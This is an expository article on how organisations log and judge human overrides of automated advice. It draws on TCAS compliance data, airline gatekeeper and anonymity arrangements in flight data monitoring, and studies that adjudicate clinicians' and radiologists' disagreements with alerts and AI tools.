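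IATA now recommends that airlines adopt Method B in their flight data monitoring, and announced that it would add the measure to the dashboard of its shared, de-identified flight database in 2025. Its joint guidance with EUROCONTROL instead lets airlines choose their method. The 2022 edition of the radar study still appears to be the latest large count of compliance in Europe.

### Why pilots did not follow

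Michalski and Drozdowski did not examine why pilots failed to comply and said this needed separate research. An earlier survey, EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), offers some evidence. Its online questionnaire was answered by 3,800 pilots from 90 countries. Of 1,321 who had received at least one advisory in the previous five years and said how many, 194 reported at least one that they could not follow or had not followed precisely.

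That is 14.7 percent of those pilots. EUROCONTROL estimated that they had not followed about 11 percent of the advisories. EUROCONTROL's one-page poster about the survey, *TCAS RA Not Followed*, says "15% of RAs not followed", but that figure is apparently the share of pilots. Earlier estimates ranged from 1 to 35 percent. The lowest came from a keyword search of European incident databases, and the highest from 2011 data in which an inappropriate vertical speed counted as not following the advisory.

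The survey received 131 answers about reasons:

| Reason for not following | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Saw and/or avoided the other aircraft | 59 | 45% |
| Advisory ended before the pilot could respond | 20 | 15% |
| Too close to the ground | 14 | 11% |
| Did not trust TCAS | 6 | 5% |
| Parallel or closely spaced runways | 6 | 5% |
| Contrary instruction from air traffic control | 5 | 4% |
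| All other reasons | 21 | 16% |

EUROCONTROL judged that about 38 percent of the cases might have been legitimate. In almost three quarters of the rest, pilots relied on seeing the other aircraft, which ICAO's rules do not permit. Participation was voluntary, and many respondents were admitting to breaking the rules, so the true rate may well be higher.

The survey only partly fits the radar data. Pilots reported that 46 percent of the advisories they had not followed came below 3,000 feet, compared with 13 percent of those they had followed. This makes sense if they were relying on their eyes, since other aircraft are easier to see and identify at low altitude. But Michalski and Drozdowski found poor compliance at high altitude too. Above about 29,000 feet, pilots followed only 4 of 28 climb advisories under Method A, and in most of the other cases they responded too weakly.

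One likely explanation is that pilots can report only the failures they know about. A pilot who climbs at 900 feet per minute instead of the required 1,500 may remember having obeyed. The radar shows a shortfall, but the pilot did not disagree with TCAS.

### What counts as disagreement with an AI system

EUROCONTROL's survey report separates four ways a pilot can fail to follow an advisory: not noticing it, misunderstanding it, deciding against it, or trying to follow it and doing so badly. Only deciding against it is a disagreement in the ordinary sense, but all four can be logged as one. An override log that stores only the recommendation and the outcome would not distinguish between them.

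A sepsis alert can produce at least five kinds of entry that a reviewer would need to tell apart:

| What happened | Example | What a simple log would probably show |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary decision | A nurse refuses to give the recommended fluids | Override |
| Partial change | A physician orders half the recommended fluids | Depends on the limit |
| Delay | A nurse examines the patient first and draws blood two hours later | Depends on when the software checks |
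| Silent disagreement | A nurse draws blood although she thinks the alert is wrong | Agreement |
| Dismissal without reading | A nurse closes the alert to get to another screen | Override |

The contrary decision is the easiest disagreement to detect, but the software still has to account for what was already happening when its advice appeared. Suppose it advises stopping a drug while an infusion is running. If it checks a minute later and the drug is still flowing, it may record an override even though the nurse is on her way to turn the pump off. Method A makes the same mistake with the climbing aircraft. To avoid it, the log has to show what the person changed after the advice appeared.

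When a person only partly changes an algorithm's recommendation, someone has to decide how large a difference counts as a disagreement. If naviHealth's 1 percent target had applied to each patient, the limit on a predicted stay of 16.6 days would have been about four hours. A patient who left the next morning would have exceeded that limit, but few people would say the discharge showed disagreement with the algorithm.

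A time limit needs the same arithmetic as the 8-second test. If a hospital expects antibiotics within 60 minutes of a sepsis alert, but a nurse needs 15 minutes to assess the patient and the pharmacy takes 50 to deliver the drug, a nurse who does everything right will take 65 minutes. The log would record a late response for every patient, and a manager who searched it by name would find the worst records among the nurses with the most sepsis patients. The hospital could avoid this by basing the limit on how fast a competent nurse can respond, or by timing only the steps the nurse controls.

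Recommendations can also change or disappear. In the radar study, 169 first advisories changed before the encounter ended, and the 20 survey answers about short advisories show that pilots sometimes had no time to act. A risk score that updates every few minutes creates the same problem. A nurse who appears to have ignored a score of 80 may have seen a score of 40 when she made her decision, so a fair log would have to store the score she saw.

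Silent disagreement, like Melissa Beebe's at UC Davis, does not show in the action a person takes. If the software recommends doing nothing, a person who agrees and a person who never looked also produce the same record. An organisation could detect some silent disagreement by asking people to record their own judgment before they see the software's recommendation. This takes time and creates a second record that someone could use against them. A nurse who expects blame might wait to see the recommendation before recording her judgment, or write down what she expects the software to recommend.

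When someone dismisses an alert without reading it, the log records an override even though the person formed no view about the advice. Software can record how long an alert stayed open. Half a second is too short to read a paragraph, but it may be long enough for a nurse to recognise the fourth identical alert about a patient she has just examined. A short viewing time is therefore a reason to look at the case more closely, but on its own it is weak evidence of carelessness.

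What an organisation counts as a disagreement also affects what people do. If it logs careful delays and small adjustments as overrides, clinicians have to fear the consequences of many decisions in which they did not reject the advice.

### Reason codes

A *reason code* is a short explanation that a person picks from a menu when they override a recommendation, such as "patient already treated" or "alert not relevant". Clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians alerts, predictions or recommendations about a patient, can require a code before the clinician continues. Codes are quick to enter and easy to count. If most overrides of an alert carry the code "already treated", the alert is probably firing too late or missing the treatment record.

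A reason code can distinguish some cases that look the same from the action alone. But the person whose conduct is on record chooses the code, and may pick the safest answer. A busy nurse may also pick whichever code is at the top of the menu. Reviewers can test for this by changing the order of the codes, or by comparing a sample of them with the patients' notes.

The menu also limits what people can say, as it did for Polish counsellors interviewing homeless people. None of the 20 reasons in EUROCONTROL's published list mentions fear of consequences, so the survey cannot show how often pilots hesitated for the reason the FAA guidance gave. The largest category also combines seeing the other aircraft with avoiding it, so a pilot who watched and did nothing gave the same answer as one who turned away.

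Someone also has to decide which reasons are acceptable. EUROCONTROL's 38 percent includes a group of advisories "deemed to be false/incorrect". The numbers add up only if that group comes from the six pilots who answered that they did not trust TCAS. Distrusting a system is different from finding that it gave a false warning on a particular day. Without those six answers, the possibly legitimate share falls from 38 to 34 percent. Similarly, an employer reading an override log could count "I disagree with the score" as either clinical judgment or disobedience.

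Free text avoids some of these problems, because a nurse can write that the patient has leukaemia and that the software doesn't account for it. But it takes longer to review and to write, which helped deter Polish counsellors from changing a profile. If only people who override have to enter a reason code, they still have extra work, though less than with free text, and the log doesn't show why the others followed the advice, including those who thought it was wrong.

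## Who may learn the person's name

A reason code often leaves out why someone overrode the software, and a flight recording leaves out even more. To find out, somebody has to learn who the person was and ask them. Airlines usually give this job to a *gatekeeper*, a trusted person who alone can link flight data to a crew. The gatekeeper, normally a pilot from the pilots' union, talks to the crew and reports what they said without naming them.

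The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), an advisory circular, includes a model plan that US airlines can adapt. *Preparing a Memorandum of Understanding for an FDM Programme* (2015) is advice from the European Operators Flight Data Monitoring Forum, a voluntary industry group. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, publishes it but does not treat it as official guidance. IFALPA's *Template Agreement for a Flight Data Analysis Programme (FDAP)* (2023) is a contract that the international pilots' federation wants airlines and unions to sign. None of these texts is binding, so an airline's own agreement may differ from all of them.

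### One flagged flight

Suppose an airliner descends at 1,400 feet per minute on final approach, and the airline's limit is 1,000. Mechanics first have to collect the recording, which the FAA says they may do every 3 to 20 days unless the aircraft sends its data wirelessly. The raw recording can still identify the crew, and the people handling it may work for an outside contractor.

At the airline's flight data office, software hides the details that could identify the crew and flags the descent for an analyst to check. In the FAA's model plan, the office has seven business days after receiving the data to finish this check. It then permanently removes the identifying details, and nobody can contact the crew after that.

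If mechanics collected the recording after 20 days, the pilots could get a call about a month after the flight. By then they may have forgotten the details. NBAA, the US business aviation association, points out that crews remember more when an operator analyses its data more often.

The flag then goes to a monitoring group. IFALPA's version includes people from the safety, training and flight operations departments, an analyst, and union representatives. In the FAA's model plan, the group meets once a month. If the office deletes the link after seven business days, the link for roughly two thirds of flights will be gone before the next meeting, so in practice someone has to decide between meetings whether to call.

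A call may not be necessary if many crews descend too fast at that runway. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest pilots' union in North America, says gatekeepers can often recognise this pattern because they fly the same routes.

If this descent is unusual, the airline may want to hear from the crew. The FAA's circular requires the gatekeeper to agree before anyone follows up with a pilot. Under IFALPA's template, the flight data manager, a fleet representative and the union representative choose the follow-up together. The European Operators Flight Data Monitoring Forum recommends setting the criteria for a call in advance, for instance with a severity scale. This makes it harder for a manager to ask for a call just out of curiosity about a particular pilot.

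The gatekeeper looks up the names and phones the crew. The captain might explain that a controller kept the aircraft high and was late in clearing it to descend. Under IFALPA's template, the union writes a report of the interview and sends it to both the group and the crew, so the pilots can check what the gatekeeper told the group.

The group can then raise the late clearance with air traffic control, change the airline's procedure, suggest training, or close the case. Its records may describe the conversation and any training but must not name the pilot, and nothing goes on the pilot's personal file. IFALPA also wants the group to count the calls it asks for, because pilots may take them less seriously if they become routine.

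Finally, the airline deletes the link between the data and the crew. The three texts set very different limits:

| | US model plan | European forum | Pilots' template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agrees to a call | Gatekeeper must agree | Safety manager and gatekeeper, using criteria set in advance | Flight data manager, fleet representative and union representative |
| When the link goes | Seven business days after the data arrive | Six months is one suggestion | After the legal minimum, or a period the airline and union agree |
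| What the airline keeps | Trends, for a period its committees set | Data without names for five years | Records without names |

Keeping a name for only seven business days gives managers little time to misuse it, but also makes a careful inquiry difficult. Six months is long enough to notice that a pilot keeps having the same problem.

The access rights follow from the procedure:

| Role | What the person sees | Can the person learn the name? |
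|---|---|---|
| Mechanic or contractor | Raw recording in transit | Possibly, unless the airline encrypts it |
| Analyst | Flight data with identifying details hidden | Normally no |
| Monitoring group | Flagged events, trends and the gatekeeper's accounts | Only under a stated exception |
| Gatekeeper | Flight data and the link to the crew | Yes, until the link goes |
| Safety manager | Depends on the airline | At some airlines, yes |
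| FAA inspector | Summary data and trends | No |

The safety manager's access varies most. The European forum describes one arrangement in which only the safety manager can see everything, and another in which the airline and the pilots agree on a gatekeeper. The forum also warns that IT staff may have access to the company servers that hold the data.

### Two routes for a resolution advisory

The procedure changes if the pilots have already reported the event. IATA and EUROCONTROL describe what happens with and without a pilot report after a resolution advisory, the TCAS instruction to avoid another aircraft. These advisories are rare enough that both organizations want airlines to assess every one.

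If the crew filed a safety report, the analyst attaches the flight data to it, and the safety manager decides whether to close the case or talk to the pilots. In an effective debriefing, according to IATA and EUROCONTROL, the safety manager goes through an animation of the flight with both pilots, ideally with a training captain present. Simulator training may follow.

If the crew did not file a report, typically only the gatekeeper may approach them. The gatekeeper asks them to file one, and IATA and EUROCONTROL expect that they will. If they don't and their names remain protected, the gatekeeper debriefs them.

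When the gatekeeper asks a pilot to file a report, he is also asking the pilot to give up some anonymity. According to the Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department's *Flight Data Monitoring* (2025), an airline usually does not have to hide the crew's identity when it uses flight data to follow up a report, such as one about a manoeuvre prompted by a collision warning. The department considers this reasonable because the crew have already come forward. IFALPA's template makes the choice easier by treating a late report as if the pilot had filed it on time.

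Pilots will agree to this only if they trust the reporting system too. ALPA alleges that a vice president at PAL Aerospace, a Canadian company, authorised a pilot's dismissal based on information in the pilot's own safety report. It also says that most pilots at the related PAL Airlines avoid filing reports because they fear retaliation. ALPA made these allegations during contract negotiations, and they are only the union's side. If they are true, a gatekeeper there who asked a pilot to file a report would be giving bad advice.

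The gatekeeper may not be the only person who knows which flight received a resolution advisory. A pilot who deviates from a clearance to follow an advisory has to tell air traffic control by radio, and IATA and EUROCONTROL want the controller to file a report too. An airline that receives the flight's call sign can look up the crew on its roster.

### When an agreement lifts anonymity

A gatekeeper's call does not lift anonymity, because managers still don't learn the name. Agreements let managers learn it only in certain cases, but differ on what those cases are and who decides.

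**Refusing to cooperate.** Under IFALPA's template, a pilot may decline an interview with the union representative or a debriefing by the safety manager, and the airline may not punish the pilot for refusing. But if the group still thinks the problem is unresolved after an interview, it can ask for training and, as a last resort, for the crew's identity. Pilots who give the group no explanation may therefore be more likely to be identified, although refusal is not itself a ground for identifying them. The European Operators Flight Data Monitoring Forum tells airlines to set out in writing what happens when a pilot is reluctant to talk, but lets them decide what that should be.

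To track repeated events, the European forum suggests giving every pilot a code number in the software. The group might then see that pilot 417 has made four fast approaches but not know who pilot 417 is. If the pattern points to poor practice, the airline may identify the pilot and arrange a talk or training. If the training does not work, the records go to the manager in charge of crew training.

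This rule would be risky for override logs. If a hospital identified people because they had many overrides, it might start with those who know most about the software's weaknesses.

Under European guidance, an airline may set conditions for withdrawing confidentiality in cases of gross negligence or a "significant continuing safety concern". The UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* gives the same two grounds. NBAA has a longer list of events that an operator may exclude from protection, including alcohol or drugs, criminal activity, intentional disregard for safety, regulatory violations, and events that the operator also learns about from another source.

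The exception for regulatory violations could remove much of the protection. One of the sample events in the FAA's circular is climbing faster than 250 knots below 10,000 feet, which also breaks the general speed limit in US airspace. Read literally, NBAA's list would let an operator exclude a pilot from protection for briefly reaching 255 knots by mistake.

The FAA's model plan is much stricter with the airline. The airline promises never to discipline a pilot because of data from the programme, and the plan allows crew members to be identified only so that the gatekeeper can contact them. The FAA's own promise not to use the data for enforcement does not cover deliberate or criminal acts.

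Only IFALPA's template specifies a vote. The monitoring group must agree unanimously that it needs to know who the crew were, so any member can block the request, including the union representatives. The template says that the union "will normally agree" in the interest of safety. If the group agrees, the union representative makes the identification, tells the crew, and advises them that they can bring union representatives to any interview.

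The European forum wants airlines to treat each case separately, involve the crew's representatives and look for a common position. But it does not require a vote, and it says that a representative's opinion should not bind management in decisions about safety risks. An airline that followed this advice could probably identify a pilot against the union's wishes if its own agreement allowed it.

*Good Practice on the Oversight of Flight Data Monitoring Programmes* (2015), by EAFDM, a group of European aviation authorities, accepts that if the airline then wants to punish the pilot for gross negligence, it may base the sanction partly on flight data. The safety manager has to assess the case first.

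### The dispute at Horizon Air

A gatekeeper can protect pilots only if managers respect the arrangement. *Pilots*, a Seattle Times story by Gates, described a letter from the pilots' union at Horizon Air, the regional carrier for Alaska Airlines, to the parent company's board. The union alleged that managers had "maliciously and improperly used protected (FOQA) information" against the pilots involved in a serious event in summer 2018. According to the letter, the airline's entire flight data team then resigned, including the company's own representatives.

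The union also alleged that John Hornibrook, the vice president of flight operations, had overridden the gatekeepers' decisions in messages to pilots. It said that managers had identified crews when describing incidents in training classes.

A company spokeswoman, Bobbie Egan, denied the allegations. She said Horizon had not removed any protections, that it "had no insight into who the crew was" in the 2018 case, and that it had never punished a pilot over an event the programme had identified.

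Gates did not establish who was right. Egan's statement about punishment does not by itself answer the allegation about the training classes, since managers can embarrass pilots in front of their colleagues without formally disciplining them. If the company's own representatives resigned over the 2018 case, that would be the best evidence for the union, because they had less reason to side with it.

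Hornibrook does seem to have been worried about safety. In a memo to senior pilots he listed several recent incidents and warned that "if we sit back and do nothing, we will have an accident." A manager with that worry may find it hard to accept that a gatekeeper knows which pilots were involved and he doesn't.

ALPA points out that retaliation can take forms other than discipline. A manager who knows the name can delay a first officer's promotion to captain, demand unusual training or disparage the pilot to colleagues. At PAL Airlines, according to ALPA, management rejected the union's detailed rules but offered a clause that essentially promised a non-punitive programme. Keeping the name from managers is more reliable than such a promise, which would be hard to enforce against a manager who blocks a promotion and gives another reason.

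Someone also has to check that managers follow the rules. IFALPA's template calls for the airline and the union to audit their agreement periodically, and lets either side revoke it after a proven breach. In the United States, the FAA also reviews an airline's plan if the airline wants protection from enforcement. In comments to the FAA in March, Jangelis (2026), ALPA's aviation safety chair, supported this review for existing programmes as well as new ones. He wrote that the plan "helps build pilot trust" and that continued review keeps programmes consistent across airlines.

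A pilots' union wants the regulator more involved in a programme that keeps crews' names from the regulator. This is possible because FAA inspectors can check the procedure without seeing the names. The FAA's main sanction, withdrawing its approval of the plan, is clumsy because the pilots' protection from enforcement depends on that approval. Pilots could lose that protection because their managers broke the rules.

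### Small fleets

Removing the name does little to protect the person if everyone can still work out who it was. The FAA counts data as de-identified only if they contain nothing that could link them to a particular flight, date or crew. A report of a fast approach at Denver in March might fit 600 flights at a large airline but only one at a company with two aircraft.

Code numbers can also reveal people's identities. Suppose a small airline has 12 captains, and pilot 7 has two flagged flights. The roster shows that three captains flew to the first airport that week, and that only one of them flew to the second airport the week after. Anyone with the roster can then identify pilot 7 and look up every other event under that number.

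IFALPA recognises that a combination of data can identify someone, and leaves it to the airline and the union to define "identifiable data". For a small airline, this definition may matter more than anything else in the agreement. But NBAA warns operators against removing information that they need to find the cause. If the airline deleted the airport and the date from the fast descent, it might never discover that controllers regularly clear aircraft late there.

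Small operators also have fewer people to choose from. NBAA allows one person to be both gatekeeper and analyst, but says the gatekeeper should not be a manager who can hire, fire or discipline. IFALPA likewise says the union representative should not also hold a management job overseeing pilots. The European forum is more lenient and accepts the safety manager as gatekeeper at a small operator.

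The UK CAA's *Flight Data Monitoring* (2013) suggests that small fleets could pool their analysis with similar operators. Pooling would make crews harder to recognise in published trends. But each operator would have to act on its own flagged flights, so a chief pilot with five colleagues would probably still recognise the crew. A hospital would have the same problem with a night shift of two nurses.

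### Data from outside the programme

An agreement about flight data may not cover the same facts when they come from another source. *De-risking FOQA* (Norman, 2021) describes this problem from the point of view of an airline pilot who is also a gatekeeper. Since January 2020, aircraft in most US airspace have had to carry ADS-B, a system that continually broadcasts their position and speed. The public can follow these broadcasts and can often listen to the pilots' radio calls online.

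Norman writes that ADS-B data can reveal a rejected take-off or an unstable approach, and that people can use it to calculate airspeed and bank angle. A manager who saw the fast descent on a public website could match the flight to the roster without asking the gatekeeper.

He also warns that the FAA could use ADS-B data for enforcement, because its promise covers only data from the airline's programme. He wants airlines and unions to agree that "all data is FOQA data", which would extend the protection to data from any system that can record or transmit, even the in-flight entertainment system.

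This would stop a manager from getting around the gatekeeper, as long as the airline kept to the agreement. But a contract between an airline and a union cannot bind the FAA, a journalist or a passenger's lawyer.

Outside data can also be worse evidence than data from the onboard recorder. Some recorders store more than 2,000 measurements, while ADS-B gives little more than the aircraft's path and speed. A manager relying on ADS-B could know the pilot's name but not why the pilot descended fast. Similarly, a hospital could lock its override log and still leave the same information in the patient's record, where a manager can see who cancelled an order and when.

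### Does anonymity prevent coaching?

A manager could object that anonymity protects pilots rather than passengers. When a pilot keeps flying unstable approaches, passengers would be safer if an instructor knew the pilot's name and could help.

Under the European guidance that the European Operators Flight Data Monitoring Forum quotes, the gatekeeper who contacts the pilot should also give advice and recommend action, which can include retraining. IFALPA's template allows extra training as long as it is confidential and is not a test or a disciplinary measure. An instructor will meet the pilot, but the pilot's managers need not know why the training took place.

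Airlines can also correct a common mistake without contacting anyone individually. A senior Alaska Airlines captain told Gates about a 2002 rule against using the wing spoilers on Boeing 737s above 270 knots. The next month, the airline showed its pilots that they had broken the rule 45 times, and the month after that, the number fell to one. This is one captain's recollection of two months, but it suggests that many of the pilots only needed a reminder.

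That would not help a pilot who has a problem of his own, so the objection is stronger here. If the airline deletes the link after seven business days, a pilot with one bad approach a month will look like twelve different pilots over a year. The gatekeeper might remember the name, but a large airline may have several gatekeepers, and they may change. Keeping the link for six months or using code numbers would reveal the pattern, but would also give managers more information to misuse.

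The guidance describes what gatekeepers should do but not what happens to the pilots afterwards, so it is also uncertain how well gatekeepers coach. A pilot may be more honest with a colleague from the union than with a manager, but the colleague cannot make him take the advice. If the pilot also turns down the training, the group has to choose between learning his name and leaving the problem unaddressed.

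## Finding out who was right

A gatekeeper can learn from a crew why they descended fast, but someone still has to decide whether they were wrong to do it. The same decision is needed for every entry in an override log, since either the person or the software may have been right. An *adjudication* is a reviewer's finding on which was right in a given case.

Hospitals have a lot of experience with disagreements between people and software. Their prescribing software warns clinicians about allergies, doses and drug interactions, and clinicians dismiss most of the warnings. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46 to 96 percent. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (2026) reports a rate of 98 percent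 for 850,672 alerts in 2023. These rates do not show how often clinicians were wrong. In the studies that Poly and colleagues covered, reviewers considered between 29 and 100 percent of overrides appropriate.

### How reviewers judge an overridden alert

Researchers usually draw a sample of overrides, agree on written criteria for when an override is appropriate, and have clinicians check each case against the patient's chart. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) reports such a review of alerts about drugs that can harm patients with weak kidneys. Over three years, prescribers at primary care practices linked to two Boston teaching hospitals overrode 3,221 of 4,120 such alerts. The researchers sampled 300 overrides, two thirds of them from the 25 prescribers who overrode most often, and could assess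 289.

Reviewers checked how the patient's kidney function had changed over six months, whether the chart contained evidence of the prescriber's stated reason, and whether the prescriber had tried a substitute drug. If two reviewers disagreed, a third helped settle the case. They found 85 of the 289 overrides (29 percent) appropriate.

The most frequent overriders did about as well as the comparison group. Reviewers approved 28 percent of their overrides, compared with 32 percent of the comparison group's. Both groups overrode most of their alerts, 95 percent for the frequent overriders and 79 percent for the comparison group, so the study did not test them against prescribers who usually follow alerts. Still, override rates would have done very little to help a manager find bad decisions. The reviewers knew they might be looking at frequent overriders but did not know anyone's rate, so a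 prescriber's reputation is unlikely to have affected the result much.

In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), Slight, Seger and colleagues studied drug-interaction alerts at the same practices. They took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, 496 in all. A physician and a pharmacist judged 338 of them (68 percent) appropriate. The researchers then checked whether the prescribers had done what they said they would. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the prescriber had given the reason "will monitor as recommended", but the charts showed monitoring in only 43. Across all the reasons, prescribers had followed through in 214 of the 338 cases. The share of appropriate overrides therefore falls from 68 to 43 percent if follow-through is also required.

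So the criteria matter a great deal. Poly and colleagues list another study of outpatient alerts from the same three years, in which reviewers approved only 12 percent of drug-interaction overrides.

Researchers report agreement between reviewers as *kappa*, which is 0 if the reviewers agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.93 in the kidney study and 0.84 in the interaction study. High agreement shows that reviewers applied the criteria in the same way, but the criteria could still be wrong. In the kidney study, the clinicians had revised their criteria until they agreed on more than 90 percent of 50 trial cases.

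### Judging the alert and the response separately

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reports a review of 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged whether each alert suited the patient and whether the treating physician responded appropriately. All the alerts concerned 20 medications whose alerts physicians often overrode.

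| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate alert | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Inappropriate alert | 340 | 8 | 6 |

Only 7 percent of the alerts were appropriate for the patient, but 92 percent of the responses were appropriate, mostly because physicians had ignored bad alerts. Scoring these physicians on compliance would have penalized them for 340 decisions that the reviewers considered right.

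The reviewers agreed much less than those in Boston, with a kappa of 0.47 for the alerts and 0.28 for the responses. These figures are low partly because kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance. If two reviewers each call 92 percent of responses appropriate, they will agree on 85 percent by chance, so a kappa of 0.28 means that they agree on about 89 percent. But they would still disagree on 11 percent, nearly twice the 6 percent that the Seoul panel finally called inappropriate. With so much disagreement, one reviewer's finding against one physician would not be very reliable.

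### From scored peer review to peer learning

Radiologists have long checked each other's work. *Quality care and safety know no borders* describes RADPEER, an American College of Radiology programme in which a radiologist who reads a new scan compares it with the previous reading and scores the agreement from 1 to 4. Departments can use such scores to calculate each radiologist's error rate.

According to *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach*, scoring led radiologists to under-report errors and taught them little. It also very rarely identified poor performers, the main potential use of an individual error rate.

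Radiology has therefore been moving to *peer learning*, which drops the score and uses errors as teaching cases. *Peer Learning and Operationalizing During COVID-19 Pandemic and Beyond* describes a department where radiologists submit some cases as required and others voluntarily, and a committee of colleagues reviews them monthly. A Leeds radiologist says in RSNA's *peer learning across the globe* (2025) that 97 percent of UK hospitals hold meetings where radiologists discuss anonymised cases. Radiologists who switched to peer learning reported more errors and found it more useful, but this does not show that they read scans more accurately.

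AI has brought back the worry about individual scores. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, reported from the European Congress of Radiology that some attendees feared a recorded disagreement with AI could be used against them. Hugh Harvey, a British radiologist, replied that trends matter more than single cases. He said that if everyone in a department keeps disagreeing with the AI, the AI is the problem, but if only one radiologist does, that radiologist may be.

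The first half of this seems right, but the second half is weaker, given how little anyone could learn about prescribers in Boston from the override rate. Another speaker, Sergey Morozov, said somebody has to check what radiologists reject. Without that check, a department cannot tell a poor radiologist from one who has noticed a fault in the AI.

### When a radiologist and an AI disagree

Breast screening has produced some of the best evidence on what such a check finds. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) covers 10,889 women who attended screening in Aberdeen in 2023. The usual human readers decided whether to recall each woman for tests, without seeing the AI's result. When they decided against a recall but the AI recommended one, human reviewers looked at the scan again. They reviewed 1,345 such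 cases and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer.

More than 99 percent of the AI's extra flags led to no cancer diagnosis, so the original readers appear to have been right in nearly all of these cases. But the reviews added 10 percent to the 106 cancers found by routine screening, and most took no more than 30 seconds. A hospital that looked only at who was right more often would miss how useful the reviews were.

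*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) had a longer follow-up, of 39 months. The study used past scans of 45,602 women in London to test AI as the second reader, with pairs of human readers arbitrating. Arbitration cancelled roughly 3,900 unnecessary recalls, but the pairs also overruled the AI on 93 women who were diagnosed with cancer during the follow-up. Of these women, 80 were diagnosed only at the next screening or after symptoms appeared between screenings. A reviewer who checked a month after the scan would have judged the human readers correct in nearly all of those 80 cases.

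It is also unclear whether all 93 should count as correct calls by the AI. Experts had marked the cancer's location in 84 of the women, and the AI failed to locate it correctly in 36 of them. An adjudicator who compared only the yes-or-no answers would have counted those 36 as correct.

Other studies counted how often each side was right. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) looked at cases where most radiologists contradicted the AI. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (2026) compared an AI's results with those of radiologists who had access to it. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025) broke down disagreements in Singapore by the reader's experience. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026) compared 650 radiology reports with the output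 of an AI tool. *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography* (2025) covered heart scans on which an AI flagged a blood clot in the lungs that the report apparently did not mention.

| Scans | Disagreements | Human right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's fractures | 86 | 76 (88%) | 10 (12%) |
| Trauma X-rays | 144 | 68 (47%) | 76 (53%) |
| Mammograms, consultants | 319 | 145 (45%) | 174 (55%) |
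| Mammograms, junior residents | 838 | 278 (33%) | 560 (67%) |
| Lung nodules | 546 | 544 (99.6%) | At most 2 |
| Lung clots | 15 | 5 (33%) | 10 (67%) |

The lung clot study started with 17 apparent disagreements. In two of them, the radiologist had reported the clot, but the software that searched the reports had missed it.

Overrides can also be mostly wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. When the two differed, they were right in 96 percent of the 395 cases where they switched to the AI's diagnosis, but in only 32 percent of the 104 where they rejected it. Because results vary so widely, a reviewer cannot start by assuming that one side is usually right. Some of the variation probably comes from how the researchers decided who was right.

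### What can mislead a reviewer

The lung nodule study shows the danger of letting reviewers see the existing answers. One radiologist settled all 546 disagreements with both the AI output and the original report in front of him, and he sided with the report in all but two. The AI may have been poor, but reviewers may also lean towards whichever answer they see first, whether it is a colleague's or the AI's. *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* (2026) includes a warning about this because its reviewers knew the AI's outputs.

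*A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (2024) describes a better order, which a British teleradiology company used for brain scans. The company's auditors looked at the original scan before they looked at the report and the AI's image. None of them audited their own reports.

Some disagreements cannot be checked against a reliable answer. In *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* (2026), the AI flagged rib fractures on X-rays whose reports did not mention any. Only some of those patients also had a CT scan that could show whether the AI was right, and the researchers chose 11 of them to review. Patients who get a CT scan are probably more badly injured than those who don't, so the results may not hold for the rest.

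Reviewers can also mistake agreement for truth. According to the figures in the trauma X-ray study, the radiologist and the AI were never both wrong. They are unlikely to have never missed the same fracture among 567, so the method probably could not detect errors they shared. Similarly, in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026), two radiologists and three AI tools all found no bleeding on 3,517 of 3,902 head scans, and only the other 385 went to adjudication. Adjudication found eight bleeds that both radiologists had missed, but it could not have found any that all three tools had missed too.

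People make decisions without knowing the outcome, so a reviewer should record separately what the evidence supported at the time and what happened afterwards. Many of the London readers who overruled the AI could compare earlier scans of the same woman, and they often said that these had changed their decision. In Aberdeen, the most common reason for dismissing an AI flag was that nothing notable had changed since the last mammogram. That can be a sensible reason even if a cancer appears three years later. Whether a wrong decision was also blameworthy is a separate question.

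Treatment can also prevent the event that the software predicted. Suppose a sepsis alert flags 200 patients, 40 percent of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Nurses follow the alert for 100 patients, and treatment protects 30 of the 40 who would have deteriorated. They override it for the other 100, and 40 deteriorate. In the log, patients deteriorated after 10 percent of the followed alerts and 40 percent of the overridden ones. Nurses appear to have followed mostly false alerts and dismissed the better ones, although the alert was equally accurate in both groups.

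A fairer comparison would estimate what would have happened to similar patients under the other decision. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for causal inference methods, such as matching patients who were about equally ill. These methods can still fail if the nurse noticed something nobody recorded.

### Why a review of overrides misses most errors

The hospital studies have mostly been about overrides, but people can also be wrong when they agree with the software. Suppose a hospital logs 10,000 recommendations, and staff override 800 and follow the other 9,200. Reviewers check 60 of each and find that 18 of the overrides (30 percent) and 6 of the agreements (10 percent) were wrong.

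| | Number | Wrong in the sample | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 800 | 30% | 240 |
| Agreements | 9,200 | 10% | 920 |
| All decisions | 10,000 | | 1,160 |

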